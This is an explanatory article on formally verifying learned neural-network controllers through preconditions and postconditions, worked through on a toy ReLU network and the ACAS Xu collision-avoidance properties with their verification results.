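# Preconditions and Postconditions in the Formal Verification of Learned Controllers

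## How a region and a requirement make one checkable property

A learned controller is a neural network that controls a physical system, such as a car, an aircraft or the level of a drug in a patient's blood. Control engineers call this system the plant. The network reads measurements of the plant and returns a command. Its behaviour comes from training, so engineers have no written rule to read and approve.

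To formally verify a network, an engineer writes down a condition on its inputs, the precondition (P), and a condition on its output, the postcondition (Q). A program called a verifier then tries to prove that every input satisfying P gives an output satisfying Q. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example of a robot whose network must not choose "right" if there is an obstacle to the robot's right. Here P is that there is an obstacle to the right, and Q is that the network's output is not "right".

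### From programs to networks

Both terms come from the study of ordinary software. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation that programmers now write as {P} program {Q} and call a Hoare triple. It means that if P is true before the program starts, Q is true when the program finishes. (Hoare's own letters were P{Q}R, with Q standing for the program.)

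Hoare's proofs go through a program step by step, with a condition between each step and the next. This is hard to do for a neural network. A person can usually say what the right steering command is, but, as *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) points out, even the designer can hardly say what the right value of an internal neuron would be. Verification therefore keeps only the conditions on the input and output and treats the whole network as one step. A Hoare triple does not guarantee that the program finishes, but a feedforward network needs no separate proof of this, because it is a fixed sequence of sums and simple functions with no loops.

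With a trained network f in the program's place, the triple becomes a precise problem. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define it as deciding whether

for every x: P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

Here x is a list of numbers, one for each measurement, and f(x) is the list of numbers the network returns. Q may also involve x, and must do so when the right command depends on the car's position. The property is the whole statement, including the "for every" and the "implies".

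The inputs that satisfy P make up the safe region. The name is a little misleading, because nobody has shown that inputs outside the region are dangerous. The property does not apply to them. It is an open-loop property, meaning that it covers a single run of the network. Checking whether the car stays on the road over a thousand runs is a closed-loop problem and also requires a model of the car.

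### The search for a counterexample

A very small network is enough to show how the checking works. It has one input and two units of the most common kind, the ReLU, which returns the larger of zero and its input:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Let P be "x lies between −1 and 1" and let Q be "the output is at most 1". A reader may notice that f(x) is the absolute value of x, so the property is true, but a verifier has to work from the formula.

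It cannot try every x, since there are infinitely many. But a "for every" statement can fail in only one way: there is some x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. Such an x is a counterexample. Proving the property and proving that no counterexample exists are the same job, and the negated version suits a computer better, because solvers already exist that take a list of constraints and look for numbers satisfying all of them. For the example the list is

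−1 ≤ x ≤ 1, a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), y = a + b, y > 1.

The last constraint is the negation of Q. A solver can handle each ReLU by cases, since a ReLU returns either its input or zero. If x is positive, then a = x and b = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, then y = −x, which is also at most 1. If x is zero, y is zero. Every case contradicts y > 1, so the constraints have no solution and the property holds.

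This method is complete but slow. Two ReLUs allow four combinations of cases (two of which here shrink to the single point x = 0). A network with 300 ReLUs allows up to 2^300, a number with 91 digits. Some solvers delay the case splits as long as possible, but Casadio and colleagues (2021) note in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

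A verifier can give three answers:

- **Proved.** No input in the region breaks the requirement. This is worth as much as the verifier's soundness, that is, its never reporting a false property as proved.
- **Violated.** The verifier returns a counterexample. Here nobody has to trust the verifier much, since anyone can run the network on that input and look.
- **Unknown.** The verifier ran out of time, or its method was too coarse to decide.

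An "unknown" result reflects the limits of the tool and the time allowed, and is not a mild form of "violated". For example, in *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for CAISAR, a platform that hands one specification to several verifiers, the verifier Marabou timed out after ten minutes on a property that the verifier nnenum proved for the same network. The scoring rules in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues' *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) fit this reading, since a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

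The negation also often confuses people reading specifications and papers. In VNN-LIB, the competition's standard language, the file describes a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds. Casadio and colleagues similarly ask whether some input satisfies P while its output satisfies Q, so their Q is the *bad* outcome. Everywhere below, Q is the requirement.

### Bounds, and cutting the region up

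Most current verifiers compute a range that is certain to contain every output and compare that range with the requirement, rather than going through the ReLU cases one by one. This method is called bound propagation. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, carries a lowest and a highest value through the network one operation at a time.

In the example, x and −x both lie in [−1, 1]. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so its values at the two ends of an interval bound its values in between. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) therefore both lie in [0, 1]. Adding the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately gives [0, 2] for the output.

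The range [0, 2] is correct, since no output lies outside it, but it is too wide to prove that the output is at most 1. An output of 2 would need both ReLU(x) = 1 and ReLU(−x) = 1, so x would have to be 1 and −1 at once. Interval arithmetic allows this because it treats the two units as if they had separate inputs. Wang and colleagues call this the dependency problem and show it on a toy steering network with two inputs, the distance and the angle of an approaching aircraft. The steering angle must not exceed 20. Plain intervals give a range of 0 to 22, but reaching 22 would again require each input to take two different values at once.

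The remedy is to cut the region into parts. In the example, when x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1], so the output lies in [0, 1]. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], so the output again lies in [0, 1]. Both parts satisfy the requirement and together they cover the whole region, so the property holds. In the steering network of Wang and colleagues, one cut narrows the computed range to 2 to 20, which is just tight enough to prove the requirement.

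Repeating this process is called branch-and-bound. The verifier computes bounds on a piece of the region. If the bounds prove the property for that piece, the verifier drops it. Otherwise, it splits the piece in two and adds both halves to the list of pieces to check. The proof is complete when no pieces remain, and the run ends early if the verifier finds a counterexample. Wang and colleagues prove that, for the networks in question, repeated halving brings the computed range arbitrarily close to the true range in a finite number of steps, though that number can be too large to be practical.

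Where the verifier cuts matters. If it cut the example at 0.1 instead of 0, then on the piece from −1 to 0.1, ReLU(x) could reach 0.1 and ReLU(−x) could reach 1, so the bound would be 1.1 and the verifier would have to cut again. The number of inputs matters even more. Halving the range of every input once gives 2 pieces for one input, 32 for five, and 2^784 for an image of 784 pixels, which is far too many to check. Cutting the input region therefore suits controllers that read a handful of measurements, but not those that read a camera. For networks with many inputs, according to *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), the leading tools split on a ReLU instead, with one subproblem in which the unit's input is negative and one in which it is not. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) credits Bunel and colleagues with showing in 2020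 that this is far more efficient for such networks. In the example, splitting on either ReLU is the same as cutting the input range at 0, since both ReLUs switch there.

Better bounds can make cutting unnecessary. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how the verifier α,β-CROWN encloses each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two numbers. If the ReLU's input z runs from a negative value l to a positive value u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). It starts at zero on the left and meets the ReLU again on the right. With l = −1 and u = 1 this gives

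ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Adding the two right-hand sides cancels x and leaves f(x) ≤ 1, so the property follows without any cuts. The lines preserve the fact that both units read the same x, which the intervals had lost. This example is unusually easy. In a real network, the lines leave some slack at every ReLU that could be either active or inactive. The slack adds up over the layers, and α,β-CROWN falls back on cutting, processing tens of thousands of pieces in parallel on a graphics processor.

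If we lower the limit in Q from 1 to 0.9 and keep the same region, the best possible upper bound is still 1, so cutting the region into smaller pieces cannot produce a proof. Li and colleagues recommend looking for a counterexample before attempting a proof. Their usual search starts from many points in the region, moves each one in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation, and pushes it back whenever it leaves the region. From x = 0.3, the output grows as x grows, so the search moves to the edge at x = 1, where the output of 1 exceeds the limit. This point is a counterexample, as is every other x in the region that is more than 0.9 from zero.

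Widening the region to run from −2 to 2 while keeping the limit at 1 also produces a violation, because x = 1.5 gives an output of 1.5. The network is the same in all three versions. A result of "violated" means that the network breaks the requirement somewhere in the region. The engineer still has to decide whether to change the network, the region or the requirement.

### What a proof still covers after a change

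Engineers change specifications frequently, but they often don't need to run the verifier again. Hoare's paper gives two "rules of consequence" for these cases, and both apply to networks unchanged. A proof for a region P and a requirement Q also covers any requirement that follows from Q (a weaker requirement) and any condition that implies P (a smaller region). For example, if outputs are proven to stay at or below 1 for all x from −1 to 1, then they also stay at or below 1.5 on that region, and at or below 1 for x from 0 to 0.5.

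A counterexample remains valid when the region grows or the limit becomes stricter, although either change can invalidate a proof. For example, if x = 1 breaks the limit of 0.9 on the region from −1 to 1, it also breaks a limit of 0.5, and it is still a counterexample after the region grows.

| Region (P) | Requirement (Q) on f(x) | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | at most 1 | proved | bounds on both halves |
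| 0 to 0.5 | at most 1 | proved | smaller region |
| −1 to 1 | at most 1.5 | proved | weaker requirement |
| −1 to 1 | at most 0.9 | violated | x = 1 gives 1 |
| −2 to 2 | at most 1 | violated | x = 1.5 gives 1.5 |
| at least 1 and at most −1 | at most −5 | proved | no such x exists |

The property in the last row holds, even though the network never returns a negative number and "at most −5" is therefore false for every input. In logic, "A implies B" means "A is false or B is true", and here P is false for every x. The verifier searches for an input that satisfies P and breaks Q, finds none that satisfies P, and correctly reports a proof. Logicians say that such a property holds vacuously.

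Shrinking the region is tempting because it makes the property easier to prove, but it also makes the proof less useful. In the extreme case, the region is empty and the verifier can prove any requirement. The claim that a network satisfies its specification is therefore hard to evaluate without knowing how large the region is. Producing one realistic input that satisfies P is an easy way to rule out an empty region.

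### Metres outside, bare numbers inside

An empty region is more likely to come from a mistake in units than from someone writing "at least 1 and at most −1". Networks train best on inputs of similar, small size, so designers rescale the measurements before feeding them to the network. The engineer thinks in metres, but the verifier uses the rescaled values.

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) gives the simple example of a car whose sensor reports its distance from the middle of the road. Readings run from −4 to 4 metres, and the formula (x + 4)/8 converts them to numbers from 0 to 1. If the safe region is "within 3.25 metres of the middle", it becomes "between 0.09375 and 0.90625" for the network, since (−3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.09375 and (3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.90625.

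If an engineer means "between 1 and 3.25 metres" but converts only the upper limit, the region becomes "at least 1 and at most 0.90625". This region is empty, so the verifier will prove any requirement on it. If the engineer instead forgets to convert both limits of the region from −3.25 to 3.25, the unconverted region contains the intended one, so a proof would still count by the rule about smaller regions. But the verifier may well return a counterexample such as 2, which corresponds to a car 12 metres from the middle of the road, beyond the sensor's reach.

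Daggitt and colleagues treat this as part of a larger problem. A guarantee about the whole car requires three things. The first is an argument in physical units that the car stays on the road if the controller meets a certain requirement in metres. The second is the verifier's result, which is in rescaled numbers. The third is a proof that this result, with the conversions put back around the network, implies the requirement in metres. They call the lack of a practical method for this proof the embedding gap. Verifiers are poorly suited to it because the conversions can contain arbitrary computation and the physical description can contain yes-or-no quantities. General theorem provers, which people use for the physical argument, are poorly suited to it because someone would have to write out the rescaled requirement by hand, and it can involve tens of thousands of inputs. People usually write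 the specification separately for the training software, the verifier and the theorem prover, and trust that all the versions mean the same thing.

The need for this is clearer with yes-or-no inputs than with a single formula like (x + 4)/8. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a switch that the network receives as 0.0 for "yes" and 1.0 for "no". The exact precondition is "x = 0 or x = 1", but every "or" greatly increases the verifier's work, so people commonly write "x lies between 0 and 1". This larger region contains values such as 0.97, which matches neither switch position. A proof over the region still holds for both real positions, but a counterexample may depend on a value the switch can't produce.

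Vehicle, a tool built by Daggitt and colleagues, lets the engineer write the property once, in metres, together with the conversion formula, and generates the rescaled version for the verifier. Its tutorial also shows Vehicle reporting a counterexample in the original units, so that someone who knows the plant can judge whether the input could ever occur. Even with perfect conversions, another gap remains because most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round.

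### Robustness around a data point

Much of the work on neural network verification concerns image classifiers, and there the property is nearly always robustness: a small change to the input should make only a small change to the output. In the formula that Cordeiro and colleagues give, f is robust around a data point x₀ if

for every x: ‖x₀ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x₀) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ,

where the double bars measure distance and ε and δ are small numbers. This has the same shape as every other property here. P is "x is close to x₀", Q is "the output is close to what the network returned for x₀", and the same verifiers handle it.

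Robustness properties and controller properties get their conditions from different sources. In a robustness property, the region is centred on a data point x₀, and the requirement comes from the network's own output at x₀. If that output is wrong, a robustness proof shows that the network is also wrong nearby. A requirement on a controller comes from knowledge of the plant, so the network can violate it even at the data points.

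In the small example, changing x by some amount never changes the absolute value of x by more than that amount, so f is robust around every point, with δ equal to ε. But f still breaks the limit of 0.9. No collection of robustness proofs would have revealed this, because none of them involves the limit.

A robustness property around one data point also covers fewer inputs than a property about the whole region. If a controller has five inputs, each running from −1 to 1, a proof of robustness within 0.1 of a data point on every input covers a tenth of each range, and so a hundred-thousandth of the region. Covering the whole region this way would take at least 100,000 well-placed data points, whereas a property about the region covers it in one statement.

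The advantage of robustness is that people can specify it without understanding the plant. For a controller, someone has to specify which situations count and what the network must do in them. Albarghouthi reports that a number of people in the field, himself included, think this is harder than the verification.

### Why tests cannot stand in for the proof

Hoare complained in 1969 that programmers try a program on a reasonable variety of cases, see it work, and believe it will always work. This habit is even stronger with trained networks, because people usually measure a network's success by its accuracy on a test set. Could enough tests over the region establish that the requirement holds throughout it?

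Add three more ReLUs to the example:

g(x) = f(x) + 2500·ReLU(x − 0.5001) − 5000·ReLU(x − 0.5005) + 2500·ReLU(x − 0.5009)

The new terms cancel everywhere except between 0.5001 and 0.5009, where they form a spike of height 1. At x = 0.5005 the output is 1.5005, well over the limit of 1. Testing g at every thousandth from −1 to 1 takes 2,001 tests, even though the network has only one input, and g passes all of them because the spike lies between 0.500 and 0.501. Random tests do a little better, but the inputs that break the limit make up only about 1/5,000 of the region, so a thousand random tests would miss them roughly four times out of five.

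Nobody would build this network on purpose, and a smooth, well-trained controller may have no such spike, but the tests cannot show whether a network has one. They support a claim about how often the network fails on inputs like those in the test set, which can be useful. In use, however, a controller's inputs may differ from the test set, because its commands affect what it measures next, and the plant can settle at an input that is rare in the tests. Interval arithmetic cannot miss the spike. However the verifier divides the region, any piece that contains 0.5005 has a computed upper bound of at least 1.5005, so the verifier will never report a proof.

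## Aircraft collision avoidance: the ten ACAS Xu properties

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that warns of nearby aircraft and advises the pilots how to avoid them. ACAS X is a newer system with the same purpose. Its version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises its own aircraft (the ownship) whether to turn to avoid another aircraft (the intruder). A prototype of ACAS Xu made of neural networks has become one of the most popular test cases for verifiers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defined the ten properties that people check on it.

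### From a lookup table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS X work out the best advisory for each situation in advance, by solving an optimisation problem that weighs the risk of a collision against needless alerts, and store the answers in a table. For ACAS Xu the table takes up more than 2 GB, a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, so Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and others trained neural networks to imitate it. The networks fit into less than 3 MB. Julian and Kochenderfer also co-wrote *Reluplex*, so the people who wrote the properties knew the system well.

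ACAS Xu works from seven quantities:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's nose
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's heading
- v_own, the ownship's speed in feet per second
- v_int, the intruder's speed in feet per second
- τ, the time in seconds until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

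The angles are in radians, measured counter-clockwise, so a positive θ means the intruder is on the left. The two aircraft fly in the same direction when ψ is 0 and in nearly opposite directions when ψ is close to π or −π.

The system can give five advisories. "Clear of conflict" (COC) means that no turn is necessary. The other four are weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. The designers allowed nine values of τ, from 0 to 100 seconds, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations of τ and previous advisory. Each network takes the remaining five quantities as input and has 300 ReLUs in six layers.

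A network returns five scores, one per advisory, and the system follows the advisory with the lowest score. The postcondition "never advise clear of conflict (COC)" therefore has to compare outputs, requiring at least one of the other four scores to be lower than the COC score. A limit on the COC score alone can't express this, because a COC score of 200 is the lowest if the other scores are 300 but not if one of them is 100.

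Before 2017, engineers had tested the collision avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks.

### The ten properties

The requirements came from the authors' expectations of sensible advice. Katz and colleagues wanted to rule out unnecessary turns, inconsistent advisories inside a region that should have a single one, and strong turns while the aircraft still have plenty of vertical separation. They checked the first four properties on most of the networks:

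| Property | Region (P) | Requirement (Q) | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | COC score is at most 1,500 | all 45 |
| 2 | same as property 1 | COC score is not the highest | the 36 whose previous advisory was not COC |
| 3 | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | COC score is not the lowest | 42 |
| 4 | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1,000; 700 ≤ v_int ≤ 800 | COC score is not the lowest | 42 |

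Where the table gives no limit, the networks' input range applies. It covers distances up to 60,760 feet, ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200 feet per second.

In properties 1 and 2, a very slow intruder is about 17 kilometres away from a fast ownship. In property 3 the two aircraft fly towards each other, and in property 4 the ownship is catching up with a slower aircraft straight ahead. The three networks missing from properties 3 and 4 are those with a previous advisory of COC and a τ of 60, 80 or 100 seconds. Katz and colleagues give no reason for leaving them out, but COC may well be the right advice when vertical separation will not be lost for at least a minute.

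Each of the other six properties concerns a single network:

- Properties 6 and 10 require COC when the intruder is far away, at least 12,000 feet in property 6 and at least 36,000 feet in property 10.
- Properties 5 and 9 require a particular strong turn when the intruder is near. In property 5 it is 250 to 400 feet away on the left, and the network must advise a strong right turn. In property 9 it is 2,000 to 7,000 feet away, slightly to the right, and the network must switch to strong left even though its previous advisory was weak right.
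- Properties 7 and 8 apply when τ is 100 seconds. Property 7 forbids strong turns. Property 8 covers an intruder behind the ownship and to its right, after a weak left advisory, and allows only COC or another weak left.

The regions differ greatly in size. Property 7 covers every distance, angle and speed in the network's range, while property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of that range, calculated by multiplying together its shares of the five input ranges. Property 6's region is in two pieces because "not ahead" means an angle θ either above 0.7 or below −0.7.

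### Property 3 as a formula and as a query

Under property 3, COC must not be the winning advisory when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying towards the ownship, with both aircraft near the top of their speed range.

Let y0 be the COC score and y1 to y4 the other four scores. The property is:

for every ρ, θ, ψ, v_own, v_int:
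(1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 and −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 and 3.10 ≤ ψ ≤ 3.141592 and 980 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200 and 960 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200)
implies (y1 < y0 or y2 < y0 or y3 < y0 or y4 < y0).

A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, so it keeps the region and negates the requirement. Negation turns each "or" into "and", and each "less than" into "at least". In version 1.0 of the language, names that begin with X stand for inputs and names that begin with Y stand for outputs:

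```
; the region
(assert (and (<= 1500.0 X0) (<= X0 1800.0)))
(assert (and (<= -0.06 X1) (<= X1 0.06)))
(assert (and (<= 3.10 X2) (<= X2 3.141592)))
(assert (and (<= 980.0 X3) (<= X3 1200.0)))
(assert (and (<= 960.0 X4) (<= X4 1200.0)))

; the requirement, negated: no score is lower than the COC score
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
(assert (<= Y0 Y2))
(assert (<= Y0 Y3))
(assert (<= Y0 Y4))
```

The query is written here in feet and radians for readability. A working file must use the rescaled values that the network takes as input.

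The negated requirement is a list of conditions that must all be true at once, which suits a verifier. Property 5 is less convenient because it requires the strong right score to be lower than each of the other four. A counterexample exists if any of those four scores is less than or equal to the strong right score, so the verifier has to rule out four cases.

### What Reluplex proved and refuted in 2017

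Reluplex is both the paper and the verifier it introduces. The verifier extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and bounds. A ReLU isn't linear, so the verifier treats its input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows the output to differ from what the ReLU would compute from the input.

The worked example in the paper has the same equations as the small network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) above. Reluplex must determine whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. It starts with every value at zero. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 and, to keep the sum correct, raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5 too. That ReLU now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which is impossible, so Reluplex raises its input to 0.5. This forces x to 0.5, and one more adjustment makes all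 the values consistent, so Reluplex finds an answer without splitting any ReLU into cases.

Reluplex splits any ReLU that it has to repair five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds determined whether each of the rest was active or inactive. They also gave eight simple queries to five general-purpose solvers, with a four-hour limit per query. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. The optimiser Gurobi answered three, and the other four solvers answered at most two each.

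The ten properties took much longer:

| Property | Result in 2017 | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 (for the 41 proofs) |
| 2 | violated on 35 networks, proved on 1 | 23 |
| 3 | proved on all 42 networks | 8 |
| 4 | proved on all 42 networks | 3.5 |
| 5 | proved | 5 |
| 6 | proved | 50 |
| 7 | timed out | – |
| 8 | violated | 11 |
| 9 | proved | 28 |
| 10 | proved | 5.5 |

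Property 8 is the case where verification worked as hoped. Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it.

Reluplex computes with rounded numbers for speed, so rounding errors could make its proofs wrong. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness.

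### Property 2 and the mistaken requirement

Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, and nobody retrained them to satisfy it. The verifier's results were correct, but after seeing the counterexamples, Katz and colleagues judged the behaviour acceptable and decided that the requirement was wrong. They explained that the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so a network that has just advised a turn may advise it again even when the intruder is far away.

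Property 2 is also flawed in a more basic way because it only forbids COC from ranking last. The system follows the lowest score and ignores the order of the other four, so the aircraft behaves the same whether COC ranks second or last. A network could satisfy the property everywhere and still command a needless turn, or violate it without changing any advisory that matters. Property 1 has a similar weakness, since a COC score below 1,500 may still be higher than the other four.

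Property 8 is worded better than property 2. It accepts either COC or a repeat of the previous advisory, so it allows for the bias that Katz and colleagues described. They could have rewritten property 2 the same way and run Reluplex again, but they report no such run. Their verdict of "acceptable" therefore rests on their judgement of the counterexamples that Reluplex happened to return, and no proof covers the rest of the region.

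Later results cast some doubt on their explanation too. VNN-COMP now tests property 2 on all 45 networks, including the nine whose previous advisory was COC. A bias towards repeating the previous advisory should favour COC in those nine. Yet five of them violate the property in the 2026 results that Ladner and colleagues list, assuming the list is ordered by property and network, as its pattern of answers strongly suggests. If so, something other than this bias must be causing COC to rank last in those five.

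A wrong requirement is still useful if it makes people look at behaviour they had not thought about. A wrong requirement becomes a problem when a team can dismiss any violation after the fact. It is safer to correct the requirement in writing and verify the network against the new version, so that the next network has to meet it too.

### The same properties in 2026

VNN-COMP is a fair measure of how much verifiers have improved since Reluplex. An instance is one network with one property and one time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The organisers run every tool on rented cloud computers of equal cost and normally allow up to six hours per benchmark. The best tool on a benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so benchmarks count equally whether they have 12 instances or 1,000.

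The teams vote on the benchmarks. Those with votes from at least half of the participants go into the regular track, and the others with at least one vote go into the extended track. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and thirteen tools took part. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points and solved 3,164 instances. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points, PyRAT third with 1,814 and NeuralSAT fourth with 1,726. Vibecheck was a new tool that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

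The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. Properties 1 to 4 are checked on all 45 networks, and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved every instance, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. CORA failed to solve two and NeuralSAT three. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that looks for a counterexample and then computes bounds without branch-and-bound, solved 92.

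Property 1 shows the change most clearly. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks, taking an average of 2.7 hours per proof, and reached no result for the other four. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved it for all 45, typically in about two seconds each, using a graphics processor.

The 47 violations also fill in some gaps from 2017. Reading the results in the same order as before gives 39 violations of property 2, three of property 3 and three of property 4. The networks that violate properties 3 and 4 are exactly those that Katz and colleagues had left out. The remaining two violations fall among properties 5 to 10. One must be of property 8. Reluplex had proved properties 5, 6, 9 and 10, so if those proofs were right, the other is of property 7. In that case, Reluplex ran out of time in 2017 on a property that was false, and the network does sometimes advise a strong turn with 100 seconds of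 vertical separation left.

The two sets of results disagree on one point, the counts for property 2. Katz and colleagues checked 36 networks for this property and reported 35 violations and one proof, while the 2026 list has 34 violations and two proofs for the same networks. Rounding in Reluplex or a change in the network files could explain the difference.

The benchmark now barely measures progress, because a tool can no longer stand out by solving it. One response is a benchmark called Relusplitter, which rewrites ACAS Xu and other networks into networks that compute the same function but are harder to verify. Another is to ask harder questions about the original networks.

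### Properties that need more than one run

The 2026 extended track contains two new benchmarks based on ACAS Xu, monotonic and isomorphic, each with 50 instances. Ladner and colleagues published their report before the proposers had supplied descriptions, so the properties being tested can only be inferred from the benchmarks' names and results. On the monotonic benchmark, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV found counterexamples for all 50 instances. On the isomorphic benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 46 properties and refuted the other four, and no other tool solved all 50.

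Monotonicity usually means that when an input rises, an output moves in one direction only. For a collision avoidance network, one might require that moving the intruder further away, with everything else unchanged, never raises the COC score. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't fit the pattern of the ten properties. It involves two inputs, x and u, and two runs of the network:

for every x and u: (u is the same as x except for a larger distance) implies (COC score at u ≤ COC score at x).

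VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express a property involving two runs because, as Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, it assumed a single network with a single input and a single output. Users had to merge two copies of the network into one large file. The verifier then could not share bounds between the copies, and the file it checked was not the one that would be installed in an aircraft.

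Version 2.0 lets the query declare the networks it refers to. A declaration gives each network a name and states the type and shape of its inputs and outputs. It can also mark a network as equal to an earlier one, or as isomorphic to it, a relation whose exact meaning depends on the model format. The requirement about distance then looks like this, apart from the opening line with the version number and the limits on the inputs:

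```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [5])
  (declare-output Y float32 [5]))
(declare-network g (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U float32 [5])
  (declare-output V float32 [5]))

(assert (>= U[0] X[0]))
(assert (== U[1] X[1]))
(assert (== U[2] X[2]))
(assert (== U[3] X[3]))
(assert (== U[4] X[4]))
(assert (> V[0] Y[0]))
```

The last line is again the negated requirement, in which the intruder is at least as far away in the second run but COC gets a worse score.

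Roy and colleagues also fixed other faults in version 1.0. It had no formal grammar, so different tools accepted slightly different files. It also had no way to state whether the numbers in a query were exact or rounded, and no definition of the mathematical problem a query represented. Version 2.0 adds all three, and they checked the whole definition for consistency in the theorem prover Agda. In 2026 every benchmark in the regular track came with a version 2.0 specification, and the two new ACAS Xu benchmarks existed only in that version.

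The violations on the monotonic benchmark raise the same question as property 2. When every instance fails, either the networks share a defect or good advice doesn't meet the requirement. Finding out which requires comparing the counterexamples with the table that the networks were trained to imitate.

### Why a correct advisory may not prevent a collision

All ten properties and the new variants are open-loop. But the system is meant to avoid collisions, and a collision results from many advisories in a row.

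Property 3 shows how large the difference can be. A near mid-air collision is usually defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. In the region of property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 to 2,400 feet per second, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the ownship only about 22 feet to the side in that time. Even with the most favourable angles in the region, the aircraft would pass within about 200 feet of each other. The proof guarantees that the network advises a turn, but if the aircraft are at the same altitude, every encounter in the region ends in a near mid-air collision whatever the network advises.

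Property 5 applies even later in the encounter, when the aircraft are 250 to 400 feet apart with no vertical separation. By the same definition, the near mid-air collision has already happened.

The ten properties still work well as checks for gross errors in chosen parts of the input space. Property 3 would expose a network that advised "clear of conflict" with an aircraft dead ahead, and it covers a whole region of such inputs. Property 8 exposed a real departure from the table. But neither these properties nor a longer list of similar ones can establish that following the advice keeps the aircraft apart, because whether an advisory is right depends on what the system will advise afterwards.

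### Searching backwards from the collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the closed-loop property itself: no encounter that begins outside the system's range ends in a near mid-air collision. They made assumptions that favour the system:

- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The ownship also keeps a constant speed and follows each advisory immediately and exactly.
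- The sensors make no errors.
- The system gives a new advisory once per second.

A real system would have to cope with worse conditions, but if a system fails under these assumptions, the fault is in the system itself rather than in the pilot, the sensors or an erratic intruder.

The obvious approach would be to start from every possible beginning of an encounter and follow it forwards. Bak and Tran went the other way. They started from the collisions and asked how the aircraft could have got there. First they divided all collision states into small cells. With cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, this gave 1,267,200 cells, including the choice of last advisory and whether the aircraft were at the same altitude throughout. For each cell, their program repeated three steps:

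1. Take the last advisory and compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. The equations of motion for a fixed turn are linear, so the program can run them backwards exactly.
2. Run the networks on those earlier states and keep only the states in which the system would really have given that advisory.
3. If no states remain, no encounter leads to this cell. If some of the remaining states lie beyond 60,760 feet, where encounters begin, the program has found a path from a legitimate start to a collision. Otherwise, go back another second.

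Bak and Tran avoided having to prove step 2 for infinitely many states by changing the system slightly, so that it rounds the positions, speeds and headings before they reach the network. Each earlier set then contains only a finite number of different network inputs, and the program can try them all. As a result, no verifier has to analyze the ReLUs, and the size of the network hardly matters.

A collision in the rounded system may not occur in the original one, so the program simulates the encounter again from the starting point it found, using the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft collide, the counterexample is genuine. If they don't, the program halves the size of the cells and searches again.

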